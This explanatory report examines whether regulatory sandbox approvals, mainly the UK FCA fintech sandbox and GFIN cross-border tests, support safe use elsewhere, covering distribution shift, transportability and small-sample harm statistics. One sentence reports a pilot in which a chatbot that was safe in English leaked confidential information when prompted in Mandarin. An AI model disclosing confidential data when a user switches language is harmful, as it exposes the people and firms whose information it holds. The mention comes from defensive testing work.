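# Whether an approval based on sandbox testing stays safe when the system is used somewhere else

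## What a sandbox approval shows, and what can change when the system moves

A regulatory sandbox is a scheme in which a public authority supervises a limited, temporary test of a new product, sometimes with some of the usual rules relaxed. A firm with a new lending app or diagnostic program applies to join and, if admitted, may serve a small number of real customers for a fixed period while officials watch. The term comes from computing, where engineers run suspect code in an isolated "sandbox" so that it cannot damage the rest of the machine. Britain's financial regulator popularised the regulatory version in 2016. The World Bank's *Global Experiences from Regulatory Sandboxes* (2020) counted 73 sandboxes for financial technology, announced or running, in 57 countries, with tests lasting from two weeks to two years. Sandboxes then spread to artificial intelligence. *Why AI Sandboxes matter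 for responsible innovation and public trust*, published by the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy states, cites a count of over 60 sandboxes for AI, data and technology by February 2025.

Firms that finish a sandbox test often want to sell in more than one place, and authorities elsewhere would rather not repeat work that another competent authority has already done. Both need to know whether the approval, or the evidence behind it, still supports safe use in another country, population or institution.

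Definitions of a sandbox vary. The Government of Canada describes it as temporarily authorising an innovation. The OECD's *Regulatory Sandbox Toolkit* (2025), a manual for regulators, describes a temporary waiver or flexibility, and EU law has its own definition for AI. The common features are limits on the test and supervision by an authority. These conditions make it acceptable to try an unproven product on real people, but they also mean the result may not hold elsewhere, because the evidence comes from a few people, over a short time, under unusually close supervision.

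### What people mean by "approved"

A regulator's "sandbox approval" can mean a waiver, a restricted licence, an exit report or a full authorisation. The term covers any permission, certificate or official report that rests on a supervised test, but these differ a good deal in legal force.

A waiver lifts a particular rule during the test. In a no-action letter, the regulator leaves the rule in place but says it does not intend to enforce it against the firm. Neither is a finding that the product is safe. The scrutiny behind a waiver also varies. According to ANZSOG, a school of government for Australia and New Zealand, some sandboxes assign case officers to evaluate each exemption request, while others automatically admit any applicant that meets the eligibility criteria.

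A restricted licence permits regulated business within caps, such as limits on the number of customers or the sums at stake. It is valid only in the territory of the originating authority, the body that ran or judged the test.

At the end of a sandbox, the authority issues an exit report describing what the firm did and what resulted. The OECD toolkit recommends that such an evaluation state whether the data were suitable, which of the foreseen risks occurred, and whether the results are robust enough to justify a next step. The report is evidence and does not itself grant permission. Buscemi, Simonetto and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes*, describe the EU version as something a firm can later show to auditors, separate from the formal assessment of whether a high-risk system conforms to the law. They also distinguish a "core" sandbox, in which officials give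 legal and procedural guidance, from an "extended" one that adds structured tests of accuracy, bias, robustness and security. A reader in another country therefore has to read the exit report to learn whether the sandbox included any tests.

Completing a sandbox test does not give a firm full authorisation, which is the ordinary permission to sell without the test's limits. According to the OECD toolkit, a successful test "means that the test ran as planned". The authority may then ban the product, allow it under the existing licensing rules, or allow it on condition that the firm changes the product or the state changes the rules.

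*AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) identifies the characteristic failure of regulatory sandboxes as observers mistaking participation for technical validation or certification. The paper's remedy is to write each claim in a fixed form: in this sandbox, under these assumptions and with these means of intervention, the system showed this property over these cases. A claim about deployment then holds only as far as the assumptions justify it, and under a "weakest-link" rule it can be no stronger than the weakest kind of evidence it needs. For example, if a robot arm has passed thousands of simulated grasps but nobody has measured the force of a real gripper, the simulated successes cannot support the claim that the arm is safe to stand next to.

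### Four routes across a border

The receiving authority is the body asked, by a firm or under a treaty, to accept a result from elsewhere. Its four options are automatic mutual recognition, case-by-case recognition, reliance, and a fresh approval. These terms are most settled in medical devices, where the *Playbook for Medical Device Regulatory Reliance Programs* (2026) from IMDRF, an international forum of device regulators, adapts definitions from the World Health Organization.

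Recognition means accepting another authority's decision. IMDRF adds that it should rest on evidence that the other authority's requirements are sufficient to meet one's own. Recognition is mutual when authorities accept one another's decisions, and automatic when nobody re-examines the individual product. The EU's single market comes close to automatic recognition, because a device with the CE mark, the sign of conformity with EU rules, may be sold in all 27 member states and several other countries. Goods for which the EU has no common rules are covered by a separate principle of mutual recognition, though a treaty article cited in European Commission guidance still allows member states some restrictions.

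Case-by-case recognition lets a regulator accept foreign approvals and still review individual products. Australia's device regulator accepts marketing authorisations from foreign authorities listed in Australian law, but it may audit an application, depending on factors such as the device's risk class, technology and safety record abroad. The arrangement is unilateral, meaning the foreign authorities don't have to promise anything in return.

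Under reliance, an authority gives a foreign authority's assessment "significant weight" but makes its own decision and remains accountable for the result. Singapore offers a shortened review of this kind for devices that a reference authority has already approved, if the intended use is essentially the same. Brazil requires the device to be essentially identical to the one approved abroad. Both can ask for more data or refuse.

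With a fresh approval, the receiving authority starts again, and the foreign result is at most background material in the file.

Finance has similar arrangements under its own terms. *Magnificent Seven*, an article on cross-border financial services, describes host states that exempt incoming firms from local rules after judging the home state's rules equivalent, or that defer to the home state's regulation. The World Bank suggests that reciprocal licences between sandboxes could spare firms a second application. It also suggests that cross-border sandboxes could help stop a firm rejected by one country from reaching the world market through another.

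Regulators designed most of these arrangements for finished approvals, and an exit report gives another authority less to rely on. In a hypothetical case in the IMDRF playbook, regulator A wants to accept regulator B's decisions, then discovers that B exempts low-risk devices from registration. A leaves those devices out of the scheme because B has not assessed them. By the same reasoning, a report on six months of legal guidance gives a receiving authority very little to rely on about safety.

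Recognition can also miss local differences, because its conditions mostly compare rules with rules and products with products. Two countries with identical statutes can still have very different patients, borrowers or roads. An abridged review can consider these differences if the reviewers look for them, but automatic recognition has no such step.

### Three forms of distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the cases a system was tested on and the cases it handles in use. The shift can be in the inputs *x* (such as scans, loan applications or typed questions), in how common each correct answer *y* is, or in the relation between *x* and *y*.

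Statisticians call a change in inputs covariate shift when the mix of inputs changes but the correct answer for any given input stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and used at night. The model should still identify pedestrians in the dark, but it hasn't been trained on images of them at night. A change of language can cause the same problem. In Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot, a chatbot that handled English queries safely, and would have passed an English-only test, leaked confidential information when prompted in Mandarin.

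Different prevalence, or label shift, means that the share of cases with each answer changes while each kind of case looks the same as before. For example, a disease may be ten times rarer in one country than in another but produce identical symptoms. The system can still be just as good at telling sick people from healthy ones, but a larger share of its alarms will then be false where the disease is rarer.

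Concept shift, in which the relation between input and correct answer changes, is the hardest kind of shift to see from outside because the inputs may look entirely familiar. *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts* (2026) examines models that predict whether a patient's cancer will recur. Two patients with the same recorded characteristics can face different odds of recurrence at two hospitals because the standard of care differs, or because an unrecorded factor, such as a genetic alteration, is more common at one of them.

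When a system moves, several forms of shift tend to occur together. Butler, Riley and colleagues (2026) say in *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* that such joint shifts are more common than not in healthcare. They also warn against choosing a remedy from the statistics alone, using the invented example of a sepsis model that does well at its home hospital and badly at another. The second hospital uses different monitors, so the same patient produces different numbers there. The investigators notice that the inputs differ and apply the textbook correction, which gives more weight to the old cases that resemble the new ones. This barely helps, because they needed to calibrate the instruments instead.

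### Changes outside the model

Much of what makes a system safe lies outside the software. The AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*, the report on the Singapore pilot, explains that the organisers tested whole applications instead of the language models inside them because reliability depends on context and every extra layer of data and process is another possible point of failure. Moving a system can disrupt what surrounds the software in at least four places.

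The users change when a system leaves the sandbox. People who join a trial have consented to it and may be more careful or better informed than the public. Firms in the sandbox also differ from those outside, since the OECD toolkit advises regulators to set entry criteria that pick out "the most promising participants". Bias from such differences is called a selection effect.

Clinical workflow also changes. *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025) examines how clinical practice determines what staff record about a patient and when. If one hospital orders a blood test for everyone and another orders it only for the visibly ill, a model will receive different data about similar people. The definition of the target can change as well. Butler and colleagues cite the revision of the clinical criteria for sepsis from signs of inflammation to signs of organ dysfunction,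 which changed which patients counted as having the condition.

A sandbox differs most from ordinary use in its supervision. The OECD toolkit describes regular meetings between firm and regulator, closer monitoring of riskier products, and immediate action on incidents. A low harm rate measured under those conditions reflects both the product and the supervision. Without that supervision the rate may rise, whether the product moves to another country or stays in the same one after the test ends.

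The law is the fourth thing that can change. A waiver from one authority does not bind another, so the firm may have to change the product to make it lawful under the new authority. Suppose the first country requires a professional to sign off on each output and the second does not. The same code then runs in the second country without anyone to catch the errors the professional caught.

### Carrying a result over

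Some differences between places are manageable if the right numbers exist. The simplest method is to split people into groups, take the risk measured in each group during the test, and weight it by that group's share of the new population:

risk in the new place = sum over all groups of (risk in the group) × (the group's share in the new place)

A product might fail for 2% of people in group A and 12% of people in group B. In a sandbox where 90% of users belong to A and the rest to B, the overall failure rate is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 12% = 3%. In a population where 40% belong to A, it is 0.4 × 2% + 0.6 × 12% = 8%. The overall rate rises because group B makes up more of the users, even though the failure rate within each group stays the same.

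The overall figure of 3% would not have been enough for this calculation. Failure rates of 3% and 3% in the two groups also give 3% overall in the sandbox, and so do rates of 1% and 21%. In the new population, the first pair gives an overall rate of 3% and the second gives 13%. If an exit report states only the average, the receiving authority cannot tell these situations apart.

The theory behind this method is called transportability. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, define it as a licence to transfer causal effects learned in experiments to a new population where only observation is possible. They complain that the older literature mostly lists "threats", or things that might go wrong, and seldom states the assumptions that would justify a transfer, even though researchers make such assumptions in private. Weighting each group's results by its share of the target population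 is one of the elementary cases. For harder cases, *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (2013) gives a procedure for deciding whether any valid formula exists.

The formula above holds only if risk within each group is the same in both places and the test included every group that exists in the new place. Statisticians call the first condition exchangeability and the second positivity.

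Exchangeability fails whenever a factor that affects the failure rate differs between places and is missing from the grouping. If group B's failures rise from 12% to 20% because the new country has fewer clinics to catch mistakes, the true overall rate is 12.8%, but the formula still gives 8%. Adding the missing factor to the list of groups does not always fix this. *A Review of Generalizability and Transportability* (2021) points out that the grouping cannot include whatever separates the tested sample from the target, such as hospital type when carrying results from teaching hospitals to community clinics, or location when carrying them between states. A purely Dutch test includes nobody living in Brazil, so if living under Brazil's health system itself changes the risk, reweighting the Dutch data cannot show by how much.

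Failures of positivity are easier to see. *Regularizing Extrapolation in Causal Inference* (2025) considers how to apply the results of a randomised trial of medication for opioid addiction to a wider population. The assumption fails for Hispanic women with a history of using both amphetamines and benzodiazepines, so any figure for them has to come from extrapolation. One can still put bounds on the overall rate. Suppose the new population is 40% group A, 50% group B and 10% an untested group C. Groups A and B contribute 6.8 percentage points, and C contributes anything from 0 to 10, so the overall rate lies between 6.8% and 16.8%. For most purposes that range is too wide to justify approval, and the sensible response is to test group C.

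Checking for such gaps doesn't require anyone's private records. *Transportable inference using target population summary statistics under covariate shift* (2026) develops a method that uses only summary figures from the target population, and suggests judging coverage from study designs and available summaries. As a first check, a receiving authority could compare the exit report's table of participants with its own census. *Decision-analytical models as causal models* (2026) lists accurate measurement of the target weights as a further condition, so the authority's own figures must be sound.

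### The same test where the disease is rarer

Prevalence deserves its own calculation because intuition handles it badly. Two numbers describe a diagnostic test. Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the test flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the test clears. A person who has just received an alarm wants to know something else: how likely is it to be right? With prevalence *p*, the answer is

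share of alarms that are correct = sensitivity × *p* ÷ [sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)]

For a test with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, applied to 10,000 people, the figures run as follows.

| | Prevalence 10% | Prevalence 1% |
|---|---|---|
| People with the condition | 1,000 | 100 |
| Correct alarms | 900 | 90 |
| False alarms | 900 | 990 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 50% | about 8% |

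Half of the alarms at the first site are real, compared with one in twelve at the second. Staff who have to check eleven false alarms for every real one may well stop checking. The test gives the right answer for 90% of people at both sites, so an authority that compared only overall accuracy would see no change.

The calculation assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay fixed. Sadatsafavi, Pereira and Chen (2025), in *Transportability of Prognostic Markers*, argue that both depend on how the causes of a disease are distributed in a population, so neither is an intrinsic property of a test. Their running example is loosely modelled on a gene variant that raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease. People who develop the disease by another path, such as one related to smoking, count as cases the marker missed. Where that path is more common, sensitivity is lower, all else being equal, even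 though the laboratory assay is the same.

In the paper's numbers, prevalence rises from 10.9% in the original population to 17.6% in the new one, and the share of positive results that are correct rises from 30% to 40%. Assuming that this share stays the same gives an estimate of 30%. If we adjust for the new prevalence but assume constant sensitivity and specificity, we get 42.9%, which is much closer but still wrong. So it is worth adjusting for prevalence and then doing a local check.

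### What zero harms can rule out

Because sandbox tests are small, finishing one with no recorded harm is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds. Suppose 500 users take part, and each has the same independent chance *p* of being harmed. The chance of seeing no harm is (1 − *p*)⁵⁰⁰, which equals 5% when *p* is about 3 ÷ 500, or 0.6%. Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three. After *n* cases without an event, the data are compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a true rate of up to about 3 ÷ *n*.

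A harm rate of 0.6% would mean 6,000 people harmed in a population of a million. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but we can't tell from 500 cases without harm. To lower the upper limit to one in 10,000, a firm would need about 30,000 users with no harm, far more than a small pilot can supply.

Estimates for separate groups of users are less certain than the estimate for all 500. If the 500 divide 90/10, the smaller group has 50 members, and seeing no harm among 50 people is compatible with a rate of about 6%. That group could be the majority in the next country. A rate based on a few failures is hardly more certain. Six failures among 50 people give a rate of 12%, the figure for group B above, but the plausible range is roughly 5% to 24%. With group A held at 2%, the reweighting formula turns that range into a forecast of about 4% to 15% for the new population, compared with the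 single figure of 8%.

The rule of three is also valid only if someone would have noticed the harm. A two-year test would not detect, for example, that a loan ruins its borrower in the third year of repayment.

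## The UK's fintech sandbox: what happened to firms afterwards

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in the United Kingdom, opened its sandbox to applications in June 2016. The scheme is a regulatory sandbox in the strict sense, and its participants work on financial technology (fintech) products such as payment apps and automated financial advice. Economists have followed some of these firms for two or three years after entry, so the scheme is a natural place to look for evidence that a supervised test predicts safe use later.

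### How a test worked

The FCA's *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* (2017) sets out five criteria that firms had to meet to enter the sandbox. A firm had to carry out or support financial business in the UK, offer a genuinely new product with an identifiable benefit to consumers, need the sandbox, and be ready to test. Successful applicants joined a cohort, a group of firms testing in the same six-month period, and each worked with an FCA case officer who helped design the test.

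Most start-ups needed a restricted authorisation, a licence with caps set by the firm's own test plan. The FCA could also waive one of its own rules, give individual guidance or send a no-enforcement letter. According to the FCA's *Regulatory Sandbox* page, such a letter applies only during the test and only to disciplinary action by the FCA, so it does not limit the firm's liability to its customers.

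Every firm had to write an exit plan so that it could end the test at any point with as little harm to customers as possible. Other safeguards depended on the product. Firms that used digital currencies to send money abroad often had to guarantee a full refund if the money was lost. One firm promised to sell customers' homes within 90 days or lend them 95% of the home's value without interest. The FCA made it hold extra capital in case too many homes failed to sell.

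The usual safeguard for automated advice was a check by a human adviser. In one test, customers received their recommendations immediately but were warned not to act on them until a second message confirmed that a qualified adviser had found the advice suitable.

Having an adviser check an algorithm's advice during a test protects customers but makes the results harder to use elsewhere. Suppose the algorithm gives unsuitable advice to 5% of customers and the adviser catches nine in ten of these errors. Only 0.5% of customers end up with bad advice during the test, but 5% would if the firm launched the same algorithm abroad without the adviser. Another authority would learn more from how often the adviser overruled the algorithm than from how many customers received bad advice.

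After the test, the firm writes a final report on its aims and results. If it held a restricted authorisation, it then applies to have the restrictions lifted, as the FCA's *Apply to the Regulatory Sandbox* page explains. FF News reported that participants in a survey by the consultancy Deloitte and the trade body Innovate Finance broadly supported the scheme but wanted more clarity about the point of exit.

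The firm, not the FCA, writes the final report on the test. The FCA also promises to keep a firm's proposal confidential, and to share information outside the organisation only if the firm consents or the law requires it. A foreign regulator that wanted the details would probably have to ask the firm first.

### From application to launch

In the sandbox's first year, 146 firms applied over two cohorts. The FCA accepted 50, and by October 2017, 41 of them had tested or were testing. The other nine dropped out for reasons such as failing to find a partner company. Some firms also had to change their test plans because no bank would give them an account.

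In the first cohort, 75% of firms completed their tests, and around 90% of those were continuing towards a wider launch. That is about two-thirds of the firms accepted, because the 90% excludes those that never finished. Most firms with a restricted authorisation went on to get a full one.

Around a third of the firms that tested in the first cohort significantly changed their business model before launching. The FCA reasonably counts this as a success, since finding out what doesn't work is a good reason to run a test. But those firms' test results apply to an earlier version of the business, so an authority abroad would first have to check whether the product being offered is the one customers tried.

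The FCA's *Information on number of sandbox applications received from 2021-2025* (2026), a reply to a freedom of information request, gives figures up to March 2026.

| Period | Applications | Accepted | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| First two cohorts | 146 | 55 | 38% |
| All applications to December 2023 | 629 | 172 | 27% |
| April 2023 to March 2024 | 43 | 4 | 9% |
| April 2024 to March 2025 | 52 | 16 | 31% |
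| April 2025 to March 2026 | 142 | 14 | 10% |

The second and third rows overlap, and some recent applications may still have been awaiting a decision. The FCA does not explain why it now counts 55 acceptances in the first two cohorts when its 2017 report gave 50.

Admission has become harder as applications have risen. According to *Theme 4*, the FCA's page of performance figures, the regulator gives priority to firms that can move quickly towards authorisation, including by applying within three months. It most often refused applicants because they did not need the support or their product was not innovative enough. These newer figures cover applications and acceptances but do not update the 2017 numbers on how many firms finished their tests, obtained full authorisation or launched.

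### Funding, growth and survival

Most of the independent research is about whether the sandbox helped firms raise money. Firms entered in five cohorts between November 2016 and April 2019, so *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2020) compares firms that had entered with firms that would enter later. The FCA eventually accepted both groups, so this comparison avoids much of the difference between accepted and rejected firms. The main sample contains 56 of the 118 accepted firms because it excludes large companies and firms with incomplete records.

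After entering the sandbox, firms raised about 15% more capital, or roughly $700,000 for an average deal. Their chance of raising any money in a given quarter rose by 3.1 percentage points, against an average of 6.1%. As a second check, the researchers compared 54 sandbox firms with 158 firms that never entered but were similar in age, industry, location and other respects, and again found an increase of about 15%. The effect faded after around two years.

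Firms began to raise the extra money in the first quarter after entry, when a six-month test would still have been running, so investors can hardly have been responding to the final results. Cornelli and colleagues conclude that admission itself works as a certificate of a firm's quality. They also found that the share of investors based outside the UK rose after entry. Some investors abroad therefore seem to rely on the FCA's decision, even though at that point the FCA has only decided that the firm may run a test.

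Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan (2022), in *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry*, tried to separate two explanations for participants' success, screening (better companies apply or get in) and momentum (companies do better after the sandbox than before). They paired each sandbox start-up with another high-growth start-up founded in the same industry and year. They had 46 pairs with usable company accounts and 38 with usable fundraising data.

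Sandbox companies did better than the companies they were paired with, but they did not do significantly better after entry than before. This is some evidence for screening but none for momentum. It is also in tension with the 15% increase that Cornelli and colleagues report. The later study doesn't refute the earlier one, because the two teams used different samples and comparisons, and 38 pairs could easily be too few to detect a moderate effect. If Hellmann and colleagues are right, though, a participant's good record afterwards is better evidence about which firms got in than about what the test did for them.

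Their strongest result concerns firms outside the sandbox. After a start-up entered the sandbox, more new start-ups appeared in the same industry and existing ones raised more money. This suits a government that wants a bigger fintech sector, but it also means that part of the sandbox's effect on the market comes through companies that were never tested under supervision.

Over a fifth of sandbox participants had closed, according to a 2021 count in eMarketer's *More than one fifth of fintechs in the UK regulators sandbox have collapsed*. The count has no comparison group, and start-ups often fail. The published version of *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2024) reports that entering the sandbox had a significant positive effect on survival and patenting. Both findings can be true if many participants closed, but fewer than would have closed without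 the sandbox.

A firm's survival is a poor guide to the safety of its product, because a product can fail without hurting anyone, while a lender that overcharges its customers may stay in business for years. For example, Bó, a participant owned by the Royal Bank of Scotland, was a banking app that lasted less than six months. eMarketer attributes its closure partly to missing features such as fingerprint login.

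### Missing data on harm

An authority judging whether a product would be safe in another country would want to know how many customers used it, how many lost money or complained, and how those numbers changed once the sandbox limits were lifted. The studies of funding, growth and patents measure none of this. Cornelli and colleagues acknowledged in 2020 that too little time had passed to assess the effects on consumers or financial stability, which are also hard to measure.

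The FCA's 2017 report lists as a success that all tests kept to the standard safeguards. This shows that firms followed the agreed procedures, but the report doesn't give the number of customers who took part or the number who complained. The FCA's *Innovation Insights*, which covers 2025, describes how a firm called Count Finance tested the accuracy and reliability of its automated financial advice, but gives no accuracy figure.

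The results the FCA does publish mostly concern benefits. One firm used a digital currency to send money from Britain to South Africa. Every transfer took less than an hour, and the firm's best rates were between 5% and 50% cheaper than the best alternative. In another test, customers of a large firm who used a savings tool saved significantly more than a comparable control group. These benefits may not carry over to other settings. The FCA noted that such transfers depend on fees, on how much the digital currency's value moves and on whether exchanges are available. All of these could be different for a transfer to, say, Nigeria.

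A search found no enforcement action against former participants. This is weak reassurance, because nobody seems to have published a comparison of the participant list with complaints and enforcement records. The FCA's public list gives each firm's name, its product and roughly when it joined, but not what the test found or whether the firm is still trading.

Researchers could produce much better studies with the methods they already have. Cornelli and colleagues matched sandbox participants with similar firms to compare fundraising, and someone with access to the records could use the same method to compare complaints per thousand customers. Comparing early and late cohorts would be harder, because a firm that has not yet launched has few customers who could complain.

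Doug Sarro, a law professor, studied how Canadian securities regulators handled platforms for trading crypto-assets (discussed in Allen, *Regulatory Sandboxes*, 2025). The regulators kept using their sandbox tools to oversee these platforms long after the firms had nominally left the sandbox. Sarro found that the regulators tended to act on a risk only if it resembled a familiar one from traditional finance, or after it had caused harm serious enough to attract public attention. This evidence covers one risky industry in one country, so it doesn't show how often former participants in the UK sandbox harm anyone. But it is a reason not to assume that supervisors will have found the main dangers by the time a test ends.

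### Who ends up in a sandbox

Allen also argues that what regulators learn from sandboxes is skewed because firms choose whether to apply. Firms that have designed their products to comply with existing law don't need a sandbox, and others may claim that the law doesn't apply to them, so regulators learn about neither group from sandbox tests. Regulators then reject many of the firms that do apply, often, Allen says, with few established criteria.

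This last complaint is weaker in the UK, where the FCA publishes its criteria. But clear criteria can still produce an unusual group of firms. In 2025, 87% of applicants to the sandbox and a related advice service were start-ups with fewer than ten employees, and 91% came from the UK. Under the FCA's *Regulatory Sandbox eligibility criteria*, already having significant resources for regulatory compliance counts against an applicant.

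This selection effect could bias the evidence on safety in either direction. Small firms without compliance departments may make more mistakes than the companies that later sell similar products. But the FCA looks for clear consumer benefits and firms that are nearly ready for authorisation, which should exclude some of the worst products. So a receiving authority can't assume that sandbox results are too optimistic and discount them by a standard amount.

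The customers are selected too. Small firms often struggled to find people to test on, so some worked with a bank or insurer that already had customers. An established bank's customers have a bank account and a transaction history, so a savings app that works for them might do much worse in a country where many people are paid in cash.

### What early sites failed to predict

The best evidence of how far wrong early results can go comes from trials of letters about household energy use. Opower, an American company, worked with electric utilities to send households a letter that compared their energy use with their neighbours' and gave tips for saving energy. Allcott (2015), in *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation*, collected the results of 111 randomised trials of these letters, covering 8.6 million households. Each trial had a randomly chosen control group and so gave a trustworthy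 estimate for its own site. Allcott asked whether the average result of the last 101 trials could have been predicted from the first ten alone.

At the first ten sites, the letters reduced electricity use by about 1.7%. Allcott used detailed records on some 508,000 households at these sites to forecast savings at later sites, adjusting for differences between the sites with two standard methods. The first reweighted the early households to resemble the later ones on average, much like the weighting by group used to apply sandbox results to a different population. The second used a linear formula relating savings to household characteristics. The forecasts were about 1.7% and 1.9%, but the actual average at the later sites was 1.26%.

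The forecasts were therefore too high by 0.41 and 0.66 percentage points, or between a third and a half of the true effect. Most worryingly, a sensible correction made the forecast worse. Homes with electric heating saved more in the early trials, and the later sites had more such homes (36% compared with 12%), so the linear method produced a higher forecast. But average savings fell, for reasons that the household records did not capture. Across individual sites, predicted and actual savings were uncorrelated.

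Allcott then looked for the reasons. Utilities in richer and more environmentally minded areas were quicker to adopt the programme, and their customers responded more to the letters. Many utilities began with the households that used the most electricity, which had the most to cut, before moving on to others. Investor-owned utilities tended to join later and achieved smaller savings, perhaps because their customers paid less attention to what the company sent them. It is rational to start a programme where it is likely to work best, and a fintech firm choosing where to run its first test has the same incentive.

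Allcott found that extrapolating from randomised trials at other sites still predicted a site's results better than non-experimental estimates from the site itself. The size of the prediction error can't be carried over to finance, since the Opower trials measured energy savings within one country. But the conditions for prediction were far better than in a sandbox, because the letters were nearly the same everywhere, the samples were huge, and the outcome came straight from the electricity meter. A sandbox test may have a few hundred customers, and even if none are harmed, the true rate of harm could lie anywhere in a wide range.

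Allcott also describes a surgical case in which selection did affect safety. In the 1990s, two large trials tested an operation on the carotid artery in the neck. Only hospitals and surgeons with experience of the procedure and low death rates could take part. The trials found the operation relatively effective, and its use nearly doubled. Other researchers later found that death rates were significantly higher at hospitals outside the trials, and that some patients there might have done better with drugs. The entry rules made the trials safer for patients, but also meant the results came from unusually good hospitals.

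### What sandboxes were built for

Defenders can reply that sandboxes were not set up to certify safety. The FCA created its scheme to promote competition in the interests of consumers, by getting new products to market faster and helping firms find investors. Regulators also wanted to learn about new technology early. The FCA now tells applicants to avoid applications "seeking endorsement rather than regulatory engagement". On this view, the sandbox should not be faulted for producing no harm statistics.

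This is a fair defence of the FCA, but other people do treat participation as an endorsement. Hellmann and colleagues quote a Deloitte report in which firms said that getting into the sandbox had made them more credible to investors and customers. In its *10 Year Anniversary* review of its innovation services, the FCA also advertises the finding that participants raise 15% more investment. If that increase is partly due to investors reading admission as a certificate, the FCA is taking credit for an impression it tells applicants not to seek.

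Some defenders claim that sandboxes improve safety. Allen quotes the law professor Wolf-Georg Ringe, who argues that a sandbox for artificial intelligence would speed up innovation and let regulators respond quickly, and that controlled testing can help ensure that systems are safe for consumers. Of these claims, only the one about safety needs data on harm to support it, at least if it is meant to cover what happens after the test.

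Allen also doubts the argument that regulators learn from sandboxes. She cites a 2019 report, produced for the UN Secretary-General's adviser on inclusive finance, which found that regulators could resolve most of the questions raised by sandbox tests without a live test. She also worries that officials who have helped a firm develop will start to promote it, and may then be reluctant to share what they know with regulators supervising its rivals. This would be a serious problem for an authority abroad, because it most needs to hear from the officials who watched the test.

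In 2026, the FCA plans to make more use of cohorts, which are groups of firms testing similar products, to build comparable evidence on how its policy proposals work. It has begun with stablecoins, digital tokens designed to keep a steady value against an ordinary currency. Comparable tests would make it easier to tell whether a product did well on its merits or by luck. To be of much use to another country, they would also have to include records of what happened to customers, both during the tests and after the firms left the sandbox.

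## Testing one financial product in several countries: the Global Financial Innovation Network

In February 2018 the FCA proposed a "global sandbox" in which a firm could test one product in several countries. That August the FCA and 11 partners announced the Global Financial Innovation Network (GFIN), a voluntary group of financial authorities. Nine of the partners were regulators from Australia, Singapore, Hong Kong, Bahrain, Abu Dhabi, Dubai, Guernsey, Ontario and Quebec (FCA, 2018). The other two were the US consumer finance bureau and the Consultative Group to Assist the Poor, which works on access to financial services.

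The network formally launched in January 2019. Five months later it had 35 regulators from 21 jurisdictions, according to GFIN's *One Year On* (2019), with the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund among its observers. The FCA, which still chairs the network, reports more than 70 member organisations on its page *Global Financial Innovation Network (GFIN)*. GFIN's tests are sandbox tests in the strict sense, except that several authorities supervise the same firm, each under its own law.

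### What firms asked for and what they got

Firms mainly wanted to reach foreign markets sooner. They told GFIN's founders that it was hard even to start a conversation with a regulator they had never dealt with. Some asked for "passporting", in which a licence from one country would let a firm test in the sandboxes of others. In its founding consultation, GFIN (2018) deferred this as a long-term project because legal systems differ and the rules would have to converge first. *One Year On* later stated that harmonised standards were not a goal.

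GFIN offered coordinated tests, in which each authority applies its own entry criteria, supervises the test in its own territory and may decline to take part. The consultation says that a regulator's involvement is not an endorsement, although results could inform later licensing decisions. Of the four routes across a border, this is closest to a set of separate new approvals with shared paperwork, because no authority has to accept another's result.

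A joint test arguably gives better evidence about safety than a passport, because it produces results in each country under a common plan, whereas a firm with a passport would arrive with results from home. Suppose 500 people in each of two countries try a lending app, and 5 complain in the first country and 20 in the second. The gap is too large to attribute to chance, so the regulators would learn that something differs between the countries before the app had many customers in either.

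Joint tests also give foreign regulators easier access to the evidence than the FCA's own sandbox does. Under GFIN's *Cross-Border Testing Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2020), all the regulators a firm has chosen share the information from its test, and other members may receive data that is neither personal nor commercially confidential. Like the FCA, GFIN advertises the credibility that firms may gain from taking part, although it says it does not endorse them.

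### From application to live test

A firm first chooses at least two regulators and explains why it wants to test in each place. Each regulator then screens the application separately. Those that accept the firm work with it on a joint test plan covering risks, safeguards, data and measures of success. One of them leads and coordinates the others. If the regulators agree to the plan, the firm runs a live test, typically for up to six months.

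GFIN has reported on two rounds of testing, a 2019 pilot and a first official cohort that opened in October 2020. The figures come from GFIN's *Cross-Border Testing* (2020) and *The Global Financial Innovation Network Cross-Border Testing Initiative* (2022).

| | Pilot | First official cohort |
|---|---|---|
| Regulators taking part | 17 | 23 |
| Applications | 44 | 38 |
| Firms that passed screening | 8 | 9 |
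| Firms that reached a live test | 0 | 2 |

The eight pilot firms included Onfido, an identity-checking company, according to FinTech Futures' *GFIN selects eight firms for cross-border testing pilot*. Crowdfund Insider's *FCA Announces Cross Border Tests with GFIN, Most Participants are Blockchain Focused* (2019) reported that selection did not give a firm regulatory approval or guarantee it a test. The firms and regulators then spent about six months on test plans, but no firm produced a plan that satisfied every authority involved.

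The World Bank blamed the pilot's failure on the application process, which required firms to apply to each regulator separately. One firm filed at least 14 applications. GFIN fixed this for the next round with a single online form, a guide to what each regulator could support, and a shared template for test plans. Yet the number of firms that passed screening rose only from eight to nine, so paperwork can't have been the main obstacle.

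Across both GFIN rounds, 2 of 82 applications led to a live test, or about 2%. In the first year of the FCA's domestic sandbox, 41 of 146 applicants reached testing, or 28%. The comparison is rough because some GFIN applicants only wanted an introduction to a foreign regulator, but the gap is large, and the FCA took part in both schemes.

### Why firms dropped out

GFIN gives reasons for the drop-outs but does not say how many firms each reason accounts for. Some applicants had only an early concept. Others applied to regulators that had no authority over what they wanted to do. Several of the eight pilot firms could not find partners outside their home markets. This was a particular problem for companies selling RegTech, software that helps financial firms comply with regulation. Many domestic sandboxes require a RegTech company to have a regulated financial firm to work with. In the second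 round, some applicants wrongly assumed that the regulators would find one for them.

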